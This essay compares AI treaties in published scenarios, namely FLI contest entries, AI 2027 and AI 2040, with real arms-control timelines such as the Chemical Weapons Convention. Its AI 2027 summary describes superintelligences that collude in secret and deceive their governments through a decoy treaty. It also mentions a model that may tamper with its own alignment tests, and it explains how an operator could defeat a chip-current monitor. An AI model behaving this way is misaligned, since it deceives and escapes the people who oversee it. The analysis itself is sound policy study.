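# Sudden AI Treaties in Imagined Futures and the Record of Arms Control

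## What is being compared, and how to measure it

An arms control agreement is a mutual limit on weapons, or on their testing, spread or use, between states that remain potential enemies. This definition excludes the 1919 Treaty of Versailles's ban on Germany making or importing poison gas, which the victors imposed as a peace term on a country they had just defeated. Over the past century, rival governments have reached agreements on poison gas, germ weapons, nuclear tests and missiles, though they have also failed to agree several times.

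In many published scenarios about advanced AI, rival powers, usually the United States and China, become alarmed by the technology and quickly sign a broad deal to control it. An "imagined treaty" here means an agreement on AI between states inside a published scenario or fictional timeline. It may restrict compute (the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models) or hold back superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task). Comparing these agreements with weapons treaties is reasonable, and Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a commentary on one of the scenarios, describes that scenario's plan as essentially "an arms control deal". Checking the historical record for real deals that came about in the way the stories suggest requires care about what each story claims and how to time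 a treaty.

### Contest entries, forecasts and recommendations

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) defines scenarios as "structured, evidence informed narratives that explore a range of plausible futures", and distinguishes between possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures. A plausible future may still be unlikely, and an author may prefer a future they think improbable. The office gives no likelihoods for its five scenarios, and it lists international cooperation on AI among six things that remain highly uncertain.

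Worldbuilding is a looser relative of this, in which novelists and scriptwriters construct a fictitious world in coherent detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* applied it to AI, with prizes of up to $100,000 in total, and drew 144 teams from 44 countries. Entrants wrote a year-by-year timeline from 2022 to 2045, two short stories of daily life, and answers to set questions. The rules required that by 2045 artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the range of a human mind) had existed for at least five years, the United States, the European Union and China kept an uneasy balance of power, and no major war had occurred. The institute also told entrants that "worldbuilding is not prediction" and that they need not keep to the most probable course. Entrants therefore had to explain a peace that the rules already guaranteed, and a treaty is a convenient way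 to do that, so its presence is very weak evidence that an entrant expected one. A reader can fairly judge the story's coherence by asking whether the earlier events on the timeline lead to the treaty and whether the treaty, as written, would produce the calm that follows.

A forecast has to meet a harder standard. *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, follows a race between an American and a Chinese AI developer and states that "our goal is predictive accuracy". It draws on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises (games in which people play the parts of governments and companies) and comments from more than 100 people. If a treaty appears in a work like this, it is fair to ask how likely such a treaty is at that date, given how states have behaved before. However, *AI 2027* has two endings, and the group added the second because it also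 wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. An event in that ending carries less weight as a prediction than one in the shared story before the endings split.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and released on 9 July 2026 according to Axios' *First look* (2026), is "a recommendation, not a prediction". Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some text to the newer work, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario assumes America makes only good choices, while every other country must behave believably and even try to thwart America when it has reason to. Objecting that Washington would never do this therefore misses the point. The useful objections concern the other side's reasons to sign and keep its word, and whether anyone could check. History bears on those objections, and is more relevant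 because *AI 2040* calls its plan plausible enough to aim for.

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes how the group tests such plans. The main method is to ask at each step whether every actor has already done what serves it best, given what the others are doing. Countries that sign an AI agreement would probably start looking for ways out of it, and a scenario in which they don't should explain why. The group used this method to find a fault in its own draft, in which the United States and China were to agree on a pause before AI could outdo the best human programmers. Much of the technology for checking such a pause did not exist, so the group added a crash programme to build it in an earlier year of the scenario. The group also acknowledges that the method can mislead, because people rate an event as more likely once they have imagined it in detail. One reader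 replied that leaders act from ego and whim as well as interest, so incentives predict less than the group supposes. That seems right, and it is a reason to look at what governments have done as well as what they ought to want.

### From proposal to entry into force

A treaty begins as a proposal, when a government puts forward an idea or a draft. Participants then negotiate until they adopt a final text, which states sign. Fiction usually stops at signature, but most serious treaties require further steps. Under the rules in the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a state that signs subject to ratification is not yet bound, though it has shown that it is willing to continue and must in good faith avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state binds itself by ratification, and the interval after signature gives its government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary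 laws. Entry into force is the date on which the treaty begins to bind the states that have consented. Treaties among many states commonly require a fixed number of ratifications before they enter into force. A state that did not sign can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

A treaty can fail at any of these stages. In 1922 Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the United States signed a treaty in Washington on submarines and poison gas. France then refused to ratify it, for reasons unrelated to gas, and it never entered into force.

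Governments can also bind themselves more quickly. Two governments can agree that signature alone will bind them, or they can exchange matching letters, a form they often choose for speed or to avoid legislative approval, according to the guide. They can apply a treaty provisionally while ratification is pending. Even a spoken promise between foreign ministers can be binding. A sudden agreement is therefore legally possible, although governments mostly keep the quick forms for routine business and use treaties that need ratification for serious matters. If two presidents in a story sign on Monday and inspectors arrive on Friday, the story either uses one of the quick forms or leaves out a stage.

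### Verification and parity

Verification is how each party to an agreement checks that the others are keeping it. *Arms Control Verification*, published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, quotes a UN expert panel that described verification as collecting, collating and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying. Verification is meant to expose cheating, deter it, and build confidence among the parties that comply.

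In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors enter a party's own territory. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Verification and implementation* distinguishes scheduled routine inspections from challenge inspections, which respond to a suspicion. National technical means are a state's own satellites, seismometers and other sensors, which let it observe a rival from outside without asking permission. They work well for things that are large or produce a strong signal, such as a missile silo or an underground explosion, but much less well for a chemical plant, which looks the same from above whatever it is making.

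Parity is rough equality between rivals in the capability that an agreement would limit. It matters because a freeze preserves any gap that exists when it takes effect. At a conference in Geneva in May 1925, the United States proposed a ban on exporting chemical weapons, and many states objected that this would favour countries that already had them or knew how to make them. UNIDIR's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide to the later negotiations published around 1990, records that many countries also found a ban on production unacceptable. The conference settled on a ban on use in war, which applied equally to strong and weak states and became the Geneva Protocol.

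### Seven measures and one treaty

Recording the same seven facts for every case makes the cases comparable. Three are intervals: from the recognition of a danger to the first proposal, from the first formal proposal to signature (the time to signature), and from that formal proposal to entry into force. The other four are scope, the number of parties, the means of verification, and how long the agreement lasted. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good test case because it is well documented and, like any AI treaty, has to regulate things that civilian industry uses every day.

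Counts of how long the Chemical Weapons Convention took usually start on 17 March 1980, when, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CWC Timeline*, the standing disarmament committee in Geneva set up a working group on chemical weapons. The committee's successor, the Conference on Disarmament, adopted the text on 3 September 1992, and the convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993. If the creation of the working group counts as the proposal, the time to signature was 12 years and 10 months. The convention entered into force on 29 April 1997, 17 years and 1 month after the group was set up.

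Procedure caused part of the delay. The conference had 40 members, decided everything by consensus and sat for about six months a year. It waited until 1984 to give its negotiators a mandate to work out a full treaty, and even that mandate excluded the final drafting. But inspection was the more serious obstacle, because Western governments wanted inspectors on the ground and around 1970 the Soviet bloc refused to accept them. SIPRI's fact sheet *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) credits the eventual progress to the use of gas in the Iran–Iraq war and to talks between Washington and Moscow from 1986 to 1991, in which the two governments exchanged detailed data on their stockpiles. The threat of gas in the 1991 Gulf War helped the negotiators to finish.

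The Chemical Weapons Convention is about as broad as a weapons treaty can be. Its parties may not develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they own. It also closes a gap in an 1899 agreement, in which governments renounced projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. When Germany released gas from cylinders in April 1915, it claimed that it had broken no law because it had fired no shells. The convention bans toxic chemicals based on their purpose rather than a list of objects, so it automatically covers newly invented agents.

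The Chemical Weapons Convention gained 130 signatories within two days, according to ADST, an American association that records diplomats' recollections. Ratification was slower. SIPRI counted 74 ratifications on 15 April 1997, and 87 states were parties when the convention entered into force two weeks later. The Arms Control Association now lists 193 parties. Israel has signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have neither signed nor joined. Verification consists of declarations, routine inspections of military sites and chemical plants, and challenge inspections that the inspected state may not refuse. The convention has no end date, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* notes, and has been in force for more than 29 years.

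### Where the clock starts

The remaining measure, from recognised danger to first proposal, is difficult to apply. The danger of chemical weapons was obvious after April 1915, but the first proposal is harder to date because governments were proposing to abolish the weapons long before 1980. A British draft of March 1933, at the League of Nations' disarmament conference, would have forbidden their development at any time. If that was the first formal proposal, it came 18 years after the danger was obvious, and signature took another 60. These intervals would change with a different starting point.

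| Starting event | Date | Time to signature | Time to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing of the Geneva Protocol | 17 June 1925 | 67 years 7 months | 71 years 10 months |
| British draft at the League's conference | March 1933 | about 60 years | about 64 years |
| US and Soviet plans for general disarmament, with clauses on chemical weapons | 15 March 1962 | 30 years 10 months | 35 years 1 month |
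| Chemical weapons placed on the Geneva agenda | 15 August 1968 | 24 years 5 months | 28 years 8 months |
| Geneva working group | 17 March 1980 | 12 years 10 months | 17 years 1 month |
| Mandate to negotiate a full treaty | 1984 | about 9 years | about 13 years |

Specialists also disagree about when the negotiations began and how long they lasted. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counts 12 years, ADST counts nearly 20, and SIPRI dates their start to 1968. A working paper of the Conference on Disarmament itself dates the start of discussion of a complete ban to 1961 and of formal negotiation to 1983.

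The count should arguably start in 1925, because the Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons but not their possession, and some 40 states reserved the right to retaliate in kind. On that view, the Chemical Weapons Convention completed the protocol and took nearly 68 years to reach signature. For much of that time, though, nobody was negotiating. The League of Nations' disarmament conference broke up in January 1936, and after 1945 the atomic bomb pushed gas off the agenda until the late 1960s. Those decades reflect governments' lack of interest rather than the difficulty of bargaining. The 13 years from 1980 are therefore the fairer comparison for a story that opens with frightened governments already negotiating, but the idle decades count too if the story has to bring them to the table first.

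The Geneva Protocol looks faster than most agreements if the count starts with the 1925 conference. The conference met in May and states signed on 17 June, less than seven weeks later. But the delegates had taken most of their text from the failed Washington treaty of February 1922, and counting from that date, signature took three years and four months. They also saved time by leaving out the difficult parts, verification and sanctions. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) gives 8 February 1928 as the date of entry into force. Italy, a party since 1928, used gas in Abyssinia in 1935 and 1936. The United States, which had proposed the ban, did not ratify it until 1975.

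The same choice of dates arises for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and for most other treaties. The choice matters more when there are few cases, and there are perhaps a dozen important ones. They are also not independent, because the same two powers made many of them and negotiators borrowed from earlier texts. With so few cases, an average time to signature would be of little use, and it would leave out failed negotiations, such as the League's conference, because they have no signing date. It is safer to examine each agreement separately, state the starting event for each interval, and distrust any pattern that disappears under a different starting event.

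## Treaties in the 2045 contest worlds and in AI 2027

The Future of Life Institute ran its 2022 contest because it thought most depictions of the future were dystopian and wanted hopeful ones that readers could believe. The teams included 352 people in total, and the institute chose 20 finalists. Timelines had to list at least two events and one statistic for each year. This format gives any treaty a date, but it leaves only a line or so to describe it and little room for the negotiations or governments that objected.

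The contest required every 2045 world to have an uneasy balance of power and no major war, which is much of what a treaty is supposed to achieve. The set questions, each to be answered in at most 250 words, also assumed success, so an entrant could not reply that the powers had negotiated for years, failed and then fought. One question asked how the entrant's world had kept artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe and controlled, and another asked, "How has your world avoided major arms races and wars?"

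The contest rules also required AGI to exist by 2040, which left at most 18 years for any agreement that came before it. The Chemical Weapons Convention took about that long to go from its working group to its entry into force. Because the rules excluded major wars, any crisis that frightened governments into signing had to be fairly small.

### A one-day war and the Delhi Accords

Jackson Wagner's team, which shared second prize, used a crisis of that size. *Improved Governance on the Critical Path to AI Alignment by 2045* (Wagner 2022) starts in 2024, when China encourages its local governments to automate their administration with AI. Some provinces go further and combine AI with prediction markets, in which traders bet on what a policy will do. This works well enough that other regions and rival countries copy the approach for the sake of growth, and government improves across most of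 the world.

Meanwhile, armies rush to build AI into their forces. In 2038, AI systems on both sides of the South China Sea respond to ambiguous manoeuvres by recommending more aggressive deployments. Each side's moves prompt more from the other, and for about a day the United States and China both believe they are being invaded. High-level talks end the panic, which people later call the Flash Crash War. In 2040, the superpowers adopt the Delhi Accords.

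The accords nationalise the leading AI laboratories and merge them into one international research effort, the Alignment Project, which works on making superintelligence safe. They put chip factories and supercomputers under state ownership, ban dangerous research, and impose controls on the AI supply chain similar to existing ones on uranium and long-range missiles. They also secure nuclear command systems and the technology for making viruses, but let the public keep using approved AI remotely. The accords cap inequality and the pace of economic growth, partly to stop countries from competing. Wagner calls them a provisional arrangement to help humanity through the development of safe superintelligence.

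Two years from a crisis to an agreement this broad would be very quick. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers one class of weapon, took nearly 13 years to reach signature. The accords require the United States and China to give up separate control of their best laboratories, yet Wagner mentions no inspectors and no government, company or army that resists. In the story, the countries agree because a future with superintelligence would be too strange for anyone to say which of them had won. Wagner compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own position in it. That would be a good reason to share power if governments believed it, but a government that leads in a technology usually thinks it knows its position quite well. In *AI 2027*, that belief stops Washington from signing.

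The remedy is also an odd fit for the crisis. The Flash Crash War happened because several automated systems reacted to one another too fast, which Wagner acknowledges was not really a case of misalignment (AI pursuing aims that its makers did not intend). A hotline, or a rule that keeps AI out of deployment decisions, would address that more directly than a merger of laboratories. In the story, prediction markets and AI-assisted analysts reveal the larger danger beyond the immediate cause, so the treaty depends on the earlier revolution in government. This makes the entry coherent, which is all Wagner claims for it. Wagner describes the contest's aim as "the most realistic possible story under a set of unrealistic constraints" and doubts that the real world will be so lucky.

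### Worlds in which the rivalry fades

*Core Central*, which also won second prize, came from researchers at two Cambridge institutes. One of the institutes, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), summarises it in *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). In that summary, a network of AI systems called Cores, directed from a supercomputer under Antarctica, helps to administer most of the world by 2045, and its spread has made countries cooperate more than ever before. The summary describes no bargain between rival powers. The AI comes first and the cooperation follows from it, which reverses the usual order in a treaty story.

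The closest thing to a treaty body in *Core Central* is the Preservation and Alignment Organisation, a United Nations agency created shortly after the Cores arrived. Its human and AI staff check that the system takes account of values from around the world. An AI system created the agency, which is a weakness because inspectors should be independent of what they inspect. The team gives more credit to a large increase in funding for alignment research from the late 2020s, which would not have needed a treaty. The introduction to this entry in *Imagine*, the Future of Life Institute's podcast series about the contest, raises the possibility of a world "beyond" nation states.

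Other finalists also did without a bargain between great powers, at least in outline. In the first-prize winner, *To Light*, it is the creators of AI systems who agree on an inspection process that would expose dangerous AI before its release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine*. In *Hall of Mirrors*, which took a third prize, AGI exists but has little practical effect on the world, while narrower AI splits society into separate media bubbles. The Institute's introduction to that world mentions no treaty. Wagner's *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest* describes an entry by a Kenyan team in which "digital nations" replace today's political divisions, and another in which citizens chosen by lot govern.

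### David Wood's series of shocks

David Wood also entered the contest and published his timeline, *A year-by-year timeline to 2045* (2022), on his blog, dw2. It has more conflict than the rules might suggest. In 2023, fake news spread on social media by a new kind of AI sets off riots in which more than 10,000 people die. In 2024, an offshoot of the Islamic State group releases an engineered virus, Iran and Israel fight a cyber war, and governments promise to prevent a repetition. North and South Korea exchange small numbers of missiles in 2027. A dispute over Taiwan leads to a destructive cyber battle in 2028, after which the nations of the world commit themselves "more seriously than before" to avoiding another. The promises of 2024 had evidently failed. This is one of the more realistic details in the timeline, since early promises about weapons often fail, as the Geneva Protocol did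 in Abyssinia.

Alongside these shocks, a club of democracies grows. The G7 group of rich countries becomes the D16 in 2023, the D40 by 2030 and the D90 by 2034. In 2032 the D40 countries set up a "trustable monitoring system" to reduce existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), such as the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Two years later, the D90 agrees to impose strict rules against the accidental creation of dangerous AGI. These rules are the "Singularity Principles", which first appeared in a 2021 book, as dw2 (2022) explains in *Timeline to 2045*. By 2036 the last prominent sceptic accepts that AGI exists.

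| Entry | Agreement or body | Year | What precedes it | Parties | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner's team | Delhi Accords | 2040 | A one-day military scare in 2038 | The superpowers | 2 years from crisis to adoption |
| *Core Central* | Preservation and Alignment Organisation | Shortly after the Cores arrive | The Cores' arrival | United Nations | No proposal date |
| Wood | Monitoring of existential risks | 2032 | Terrorism, cyber wars and a missile exchange, 2024 to 2028 | D40 democracies | 8 years from the first promises |
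| Wood | Singularity Principles rules on AGI | 2034 | Riots in 2023, then the conflicts above | D90 | 13 years from the principles' publication, 11 from the riots |

None of these accounts names a government that objected, and none separates signature from entry into force. Wood's 11 or 13 years are close to the pace of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The problem with his timeline is that it never mentions China, although the contest rules made it one of three balanced powers. The share of people living in full democracies is 35.7% in 2032 and reaches 100% only in 2041. If China is still outside the D90 in 2034, the rules on AGI do not bind the rival that matters most to Washington. If it has joined, it has presumably become a democracy first, and that change of regime mostly explains why it accepted the rules.

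In the contest worlds, entrants tended to end the enmity between states before anyone signed a treaty, by spreading democracy, replacing nation states or handing administration to a shared AI. The Delhi Accords come closest to ordinary arms control, because their two main parties had nearly gone to war two years earlier. Even so, the governments involved become far wiser than any today before they sign.

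### Failed diplomacy in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, the American company OpenBrain and the Chinese company DeepCent remain rivals, and human diplomats achieve very little. American officials consider an AI arms control treaty in August 2027, when they realise how fast the technology is moving. They note that large data centres are hard to hide and that nuclear treaties offer a starting point for talks. But they would rather extend America's lead. American companies hold 70% of the world's AI compute, while China holds 10%. China fears losing the race and wants a treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats fail.

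In October a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's latest model, Agent-4, may be misaligned. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. A committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether OpenBrain should keep using the model. Those who want to continue argue that a slowdown would sacrifice the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated "an eleventh-hour treaty", and they consider both options extreme and unlikely. The committee votes six to four, and the two endings differ in which side wins.

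In AI 2027, when the committee votes to continue, China makes a much better offer than before, with "unprecedented concessions" in exchange for a treaty to pause development. By November 2027 China is three months behind, and the General Secretary fears that advanced AI could allow America to bring down his government. Chinese researchers have also persuaded him that the AI itself may be dangerous. Most of the American public wants to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" He agrees with them, and the race continues.

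A pause at that point would have preserved America's lead. Washington refuses because it expects the lead to become decisive, and it discounts the danger from its own AI. The weaker side's enthusiasm for a pause probably makes Washington less willing to agree, since it suggests that the stronger side is about to win. This is the most believable diplomacy in the scenario, and none of it depends on exotic technology. It is also hard to reconcile with the Delhi Accords, where the superpowers negotiate after the idea of winners and losers has stopped mattering.

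### The sham treaty of 2029

The two countries spend 2028 building robot factories and new weapons, but in 2029 they agree to end the arms build-up and use AI peacefully for everyone's benefit. The superintelligences on both sides propose the deal's central term, which is that a single successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. The two AIs design it and its hardware together, supposedly so that it wants both America and China to flourish. Both countries then replace all the chips that ran their old AIs, under international monitoring.

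The treaty is a sham because the real compromise is between two misaligned AIs that would rather not fight each other. Consensus-1 inherits their aims and has no rival left to check it. In mid-2030, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In this ending, both countries replace their chips as agreed, and inspectors can confirm it. The treaty fails because nobody can check the new system's goals, and the only parties that understood its design had a reason to mislead. *Core Central* also has an AI-made institution, but that one turns out well. The difference between the two stories is whether the AI was trustworthy to begin with, which countries would have to establish before signing a treaty of this kind.

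### The treaty in the slowdown ending

When the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain shuts off Agent-4 and loses time building a safer model. By December 2027 American and Chinese AIs are about equally capable, but OpenBrain still has five times as much compute, so Beijing expects to fall behind again. Parity might be expected to make a treaty easier, and China wants a mutual slowdown enough to consider going to war if it can't get one.

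Diplomats consider a pause, a merger of the two research programmes, an international regulator like the nuclear inspectorate, war, or doing nothing. Both countries have already worked on the technical means of enforcing a deal. The AI Futures Project describes the main obstacle as political, because neither side wants to look as if it is giving in. Verification is also an obstacle, because neither is convinced that the technology can guarantee the other's honesty. They do nothing, and the United States tightens its controls on chip exports. In February 2028 the President's AI adviser sets out three strategies, including a compromise with China. He chooses to race and win, assuming that a deal will probably still be available if war breaks out.

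A summit in June 2028 fails over inspection. The Americans tell the Chinese that DeepCent's new model is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if China gives them access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. Arms control specialists would recognise this as the transparency-security trade-off, in which monitoring good enough to expose cheating may also reveal what an enemy needs for an attack. The Americans then supply a set of tests for China to run in its own data centres. The results indicate that the model is aligned, but nobody can be sure, because the model may have been in charge of the data centres' security and could have tampered with the tests.

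The treaty follows in July 2028. DeepCent's AI secretly contacts the American one, admits that it cares nothing for China, and offers to bargain. Each knows that it cannot trust the other, so they look for self-enforcing terms. They settle on two agreements, a private one between themselves and a public "decoy" for the two countries.

The public treaty gives both governments most of what they want. Its main provision is again a jointly designed AI, called Consensus-1, whose first duty is to enforce the treaty regardless of any later orders or retraining. Both countries will replace their old chips with new ones that can run only this AI, while standard international monitoring confirms that each is doing so. In August, factories begin converting to make the new chips, which would show signs of any tampering. Each side replaces its stock in stages so that both finish at about the same time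 and neither gains by backing out. They can replace the most important chips first. By October the new chips are a significant minority of the total, and the treaty is working.

This avoids the problem that ended the June summit, because neither country has to show its old model to the other. It also removes the need to find every chip, because once a large majority of chips in both countries run the treaty's AI, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to win something like a civil war against its own machines. The design is ingenious, but it requires both governments to give up control of the systems their armed forces depend on.

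Under the private agreement, the American AI gets most of the resources of space and the Chinese AI gets the rest. The Chinese AI also agrees to let the American AI overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few per cent more. The American AI reports the whole conversation accurately to the White House, while the Chinese AI gives Beijing only the public version. Around 2030, large pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless coup and elections follow. Countries then join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control. The treaty lasts about two years for the Chinese leaders who signed it and ends in the regime change they had feared from the start.

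The agreement comes 11 months after the first Chinese approaches in August 2027. Counting from the June summit would reduce this to about one month, but the Chinese approaches are the fairer starting point because they raised the same question with the same government. The scenario mentions no ratification in either country, and work on the chips begins at once, so the treaty must bind on signature or apply provisionally. The American public welcomes the news, and the Vice President, who was trailing badly in the presidential race in March, leads by five points by September and wins easily in November. A treaty that won votes so quickly would appeal to any administration, though a real Senate might still want to know what its private half contained.

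### A forecast that is partly a warning

The AI Futures Project does not want governments to copy either treaty. It wrote the race ending as the continuation it found most plausible, and the slowdown ending as the one it thought most likely to leave humans in control. It prefers the decision to slow down but does not endorse many of the other choices in either ending. In the slowdown ending, the people who remain in control include an unelected committee, and one of the two governments that signed the treaty has lost power.

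*AI 2027* is pessimistic about human negotiators. They fail in August, October and November or December of 2027 and again in June 2028, for reasons that don't depend on the details of the technology. The leader expects to win, the side that is behind fears staying behind, and neither will let the other inspect its work. Agreement comes only when superintelligences do the bargaining. Both endings produce a treaty, but this is little extra evidence, because the same people wrote both endings and used the same device in each, with the same name for the new AI.

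The dates deserve less weight than the order of events. When the group published the scenario, it considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but its median estimates were somewhat later. It also thought AI might take up to five times as long as in the story, or as little as a fifth as long, to go from doing most of an engineer's job to surpassing people at everything. Diplomacy in the story keeps pace with AI progress, so slower progress could stretch those 11 months to several years, which would look much less sudden compared with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

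The AI Futures Project tried to write a version in which people negotiate the treaty themselves. In that draft, both countries' leading projects stop after clear evidence of misalignment, and the governments sign a pause, enforced through controls on compute, that could last from one year to 20 or more. The group found it hard to make this feel realistic and left it out of *AI 2027*. It returned to a negotiated delay in *AI 2040*.

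## The 2029 agreement in AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040* is entirely about a delay that human negotiators arrange for themselves, an idea that had felt unrealistic in drafts of *AI 2027*. It describes its treaty in far more detail than *AI 2027* or the contest entries did, with supplements on verification, hidden projects and how the deal might decay. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project puts superintelligence in 2030 without that agreement and in 2040 with it.

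The exercise assumes that the United States will act sensibly but does not assume this of anyone else. The AI Futures Project makes a similar distinction in the text, presenting the plan's adoption as a recommendation and its effects as predictions. The distinction becomes less clear later, when the agreement grows into an international body, the Consortium, that makes a series of prudent decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, complains that readers can't tell whether this is a forecast or a hope.

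### Why the two governments agree

In the scenario, a series of alarming AI releases in the late 2020s convinces the American government that it has lost control of events. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, calls these releases "Mythos moments", after an Anthropic model. Officials want to slow the companies down, but analysts keep warning that China would continue alone and gain a dangerous advantage. The president therefore offers Beijing a joint system of regulation.

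In Plan A, Chinese leaders share some of the American worries about AI: it is moving too fast, it is disrupting society, and it might cause human extinction. They also believe they are losing. By 2029 American companies have better models, and their much larger supply of compute will widen the gap, so an enforced tie suits Beijing better than continuing the race. China had the same motive in *AI 2027*, but its offers failed because Washington thought it was winning. Plan A keeps China's motive and stipulates that Washington agrees.

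In an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, compares the deal to the way American and Soviet staffs worked together in the Second World War (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He does not expect a grand signing ceremony. Hundreds of officials on each side would talk constantly and settle details as they went. They would do this without much trust, as in the war, when Soviet agents were spying on the Manhattan Project. The comparison helps explain how the two governments might cooperate, but it is less helpful in explaining why they would, because the wartime allies had an obvious common enemy. In the scenario, both governments would have to see uncontrolled AI as a common threat.

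### Finding the chips

Each side expects the other to cheat if it can, so the deal has to be "trustless", as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes it, meaning that neither country could defect even if it wanted to. The first step is joint control over new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design advanced AI chips, and only a few manufacturers, such as TSMC in Taiwan, can make them. Washington and Beijing order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and they send inspectors to check.

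The two governments then have to find the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres that are hard to hide because they are so large and use so much electricity. Investigators trace the rest through the manufacturers' customer records. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project estimates these methods could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Similarly, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that owners could declare.

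Some of this work needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 report, notes that inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure no chips leave. The difficult part is getting permission to enter the data centres.

Accounting for 98.5% of existing chips would not guarantee that Washington could be confident about at least 98.5% of China's, though Alexander infers the second from the first. If the missing 1.5% is a share of the world's chips, China holds all of it, and China has a tenth of the world total, as in *AI 2027*, then Beijing would be hiding 15% of its own stock. The AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project on the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce a runaway acceleration of AI research. That calculation is central to the plan because it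 limits how long the open projects can safely take.

### A pause, then a long negotiation

Once countries have declared their compute, they all stop new training runs. Training produces an AI model, and inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions or do work. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes that *AI 2040* recommends beginning with "inference-only verification", in which monitors confirm that the chips are running only permitted, finished models. Checking that new training stays within agreed limits comes later because it is arguably harder. Lui warns against relying entirely on inference-only verification.

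This order lets customers keep using existing AI while training stops, but it depends on equipment that does not yet exist in usable form. According to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), the equipment was still not ready to deploy at the start of December 2026. A treaty to stop training at that point would probably have required turning off data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

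The 2029 agreement is a quick, crude halt, after which the governments negotiate for a long time over the terms for resuming training. Companies begin to train stronger models again in the early 2030s. This sequence is more believable than a complete treaty signed in one summer, and it resembles the Geneva conference of 1925, where delegates finished in weeks by leaving out verification. If the president has to decide in 2028 or 2029, as the podcast host supposed, the halt takes at most two years from proposal to agreement, but the full regime takes longer.

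The halt also favours the United States while it lasts, because American companies keep their advantage until negotiators agree on terms that let others catch up. This gives Beijing a reason to hurry and Washington a reason to delay. "AI 2040: Plan A" avoids this problem only by assuming American good sense.

### Inside the audited data centres

Both countries move their chips to licensed data centres, called "whitesites" in the scenario, which the other side's auditors may enter. Auditors also work in the chip factories to check that new chips go to whitesites. Technology in each whitesite has to show what the chips are doing without revealing their contents to the other side.

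*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one way to do it. Taps on the network record the data passing between machines. The operator commits to the records in advance, for instance by lodging a digital fingerprint of each one, so that it can't alter them later without detection. The verifier then picks some records at random, and computers with no outside connection rerun the work to see whether the results match. Checking a sample takes less computing than rerunning everything, and the operator can't know which records the verifier will pick.

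Alexander says that this equipment would take one to two years to get ready, and discloses having recommended grants to organisations building it. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that, with a serious effort, countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years.

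Friedman is more skeptical in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Friedman writes that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems do not exist, and core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Yet the scenario goes from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. One to two years may be a fair estimate for making the devices work, but countries would also have to manufacture them, agree that they were genuine and install them nearly everywhere.

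Recent experiments suggest that the engineering is tractable. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the electric current that a graphics processor, the usual kind of AI chip, draws from its power supply. The sensor sits outside the chip, so it does not depend on the software. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current and trained a program to recognize permitted work, using no examples of cheating. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the intervals that contained forbidden training, including training disguised by five methods. When an operator alternated hidden training with permitted work, the program detected all 188 episodes, with a typical delay of three seconds.

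The same monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. With one such monitor on each of 100,000 chips, there would be more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a real system would have to combine the signals somehow. The operator can also defeat the method by running forbidden training while the inspectors record what normal work looks like. That training then becomes part of the baseline, and the monitor may raise no alarm. To prevent this, an inspector would have to be present from the first day and know what the machines were doing that day.

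### Published research and private conversations

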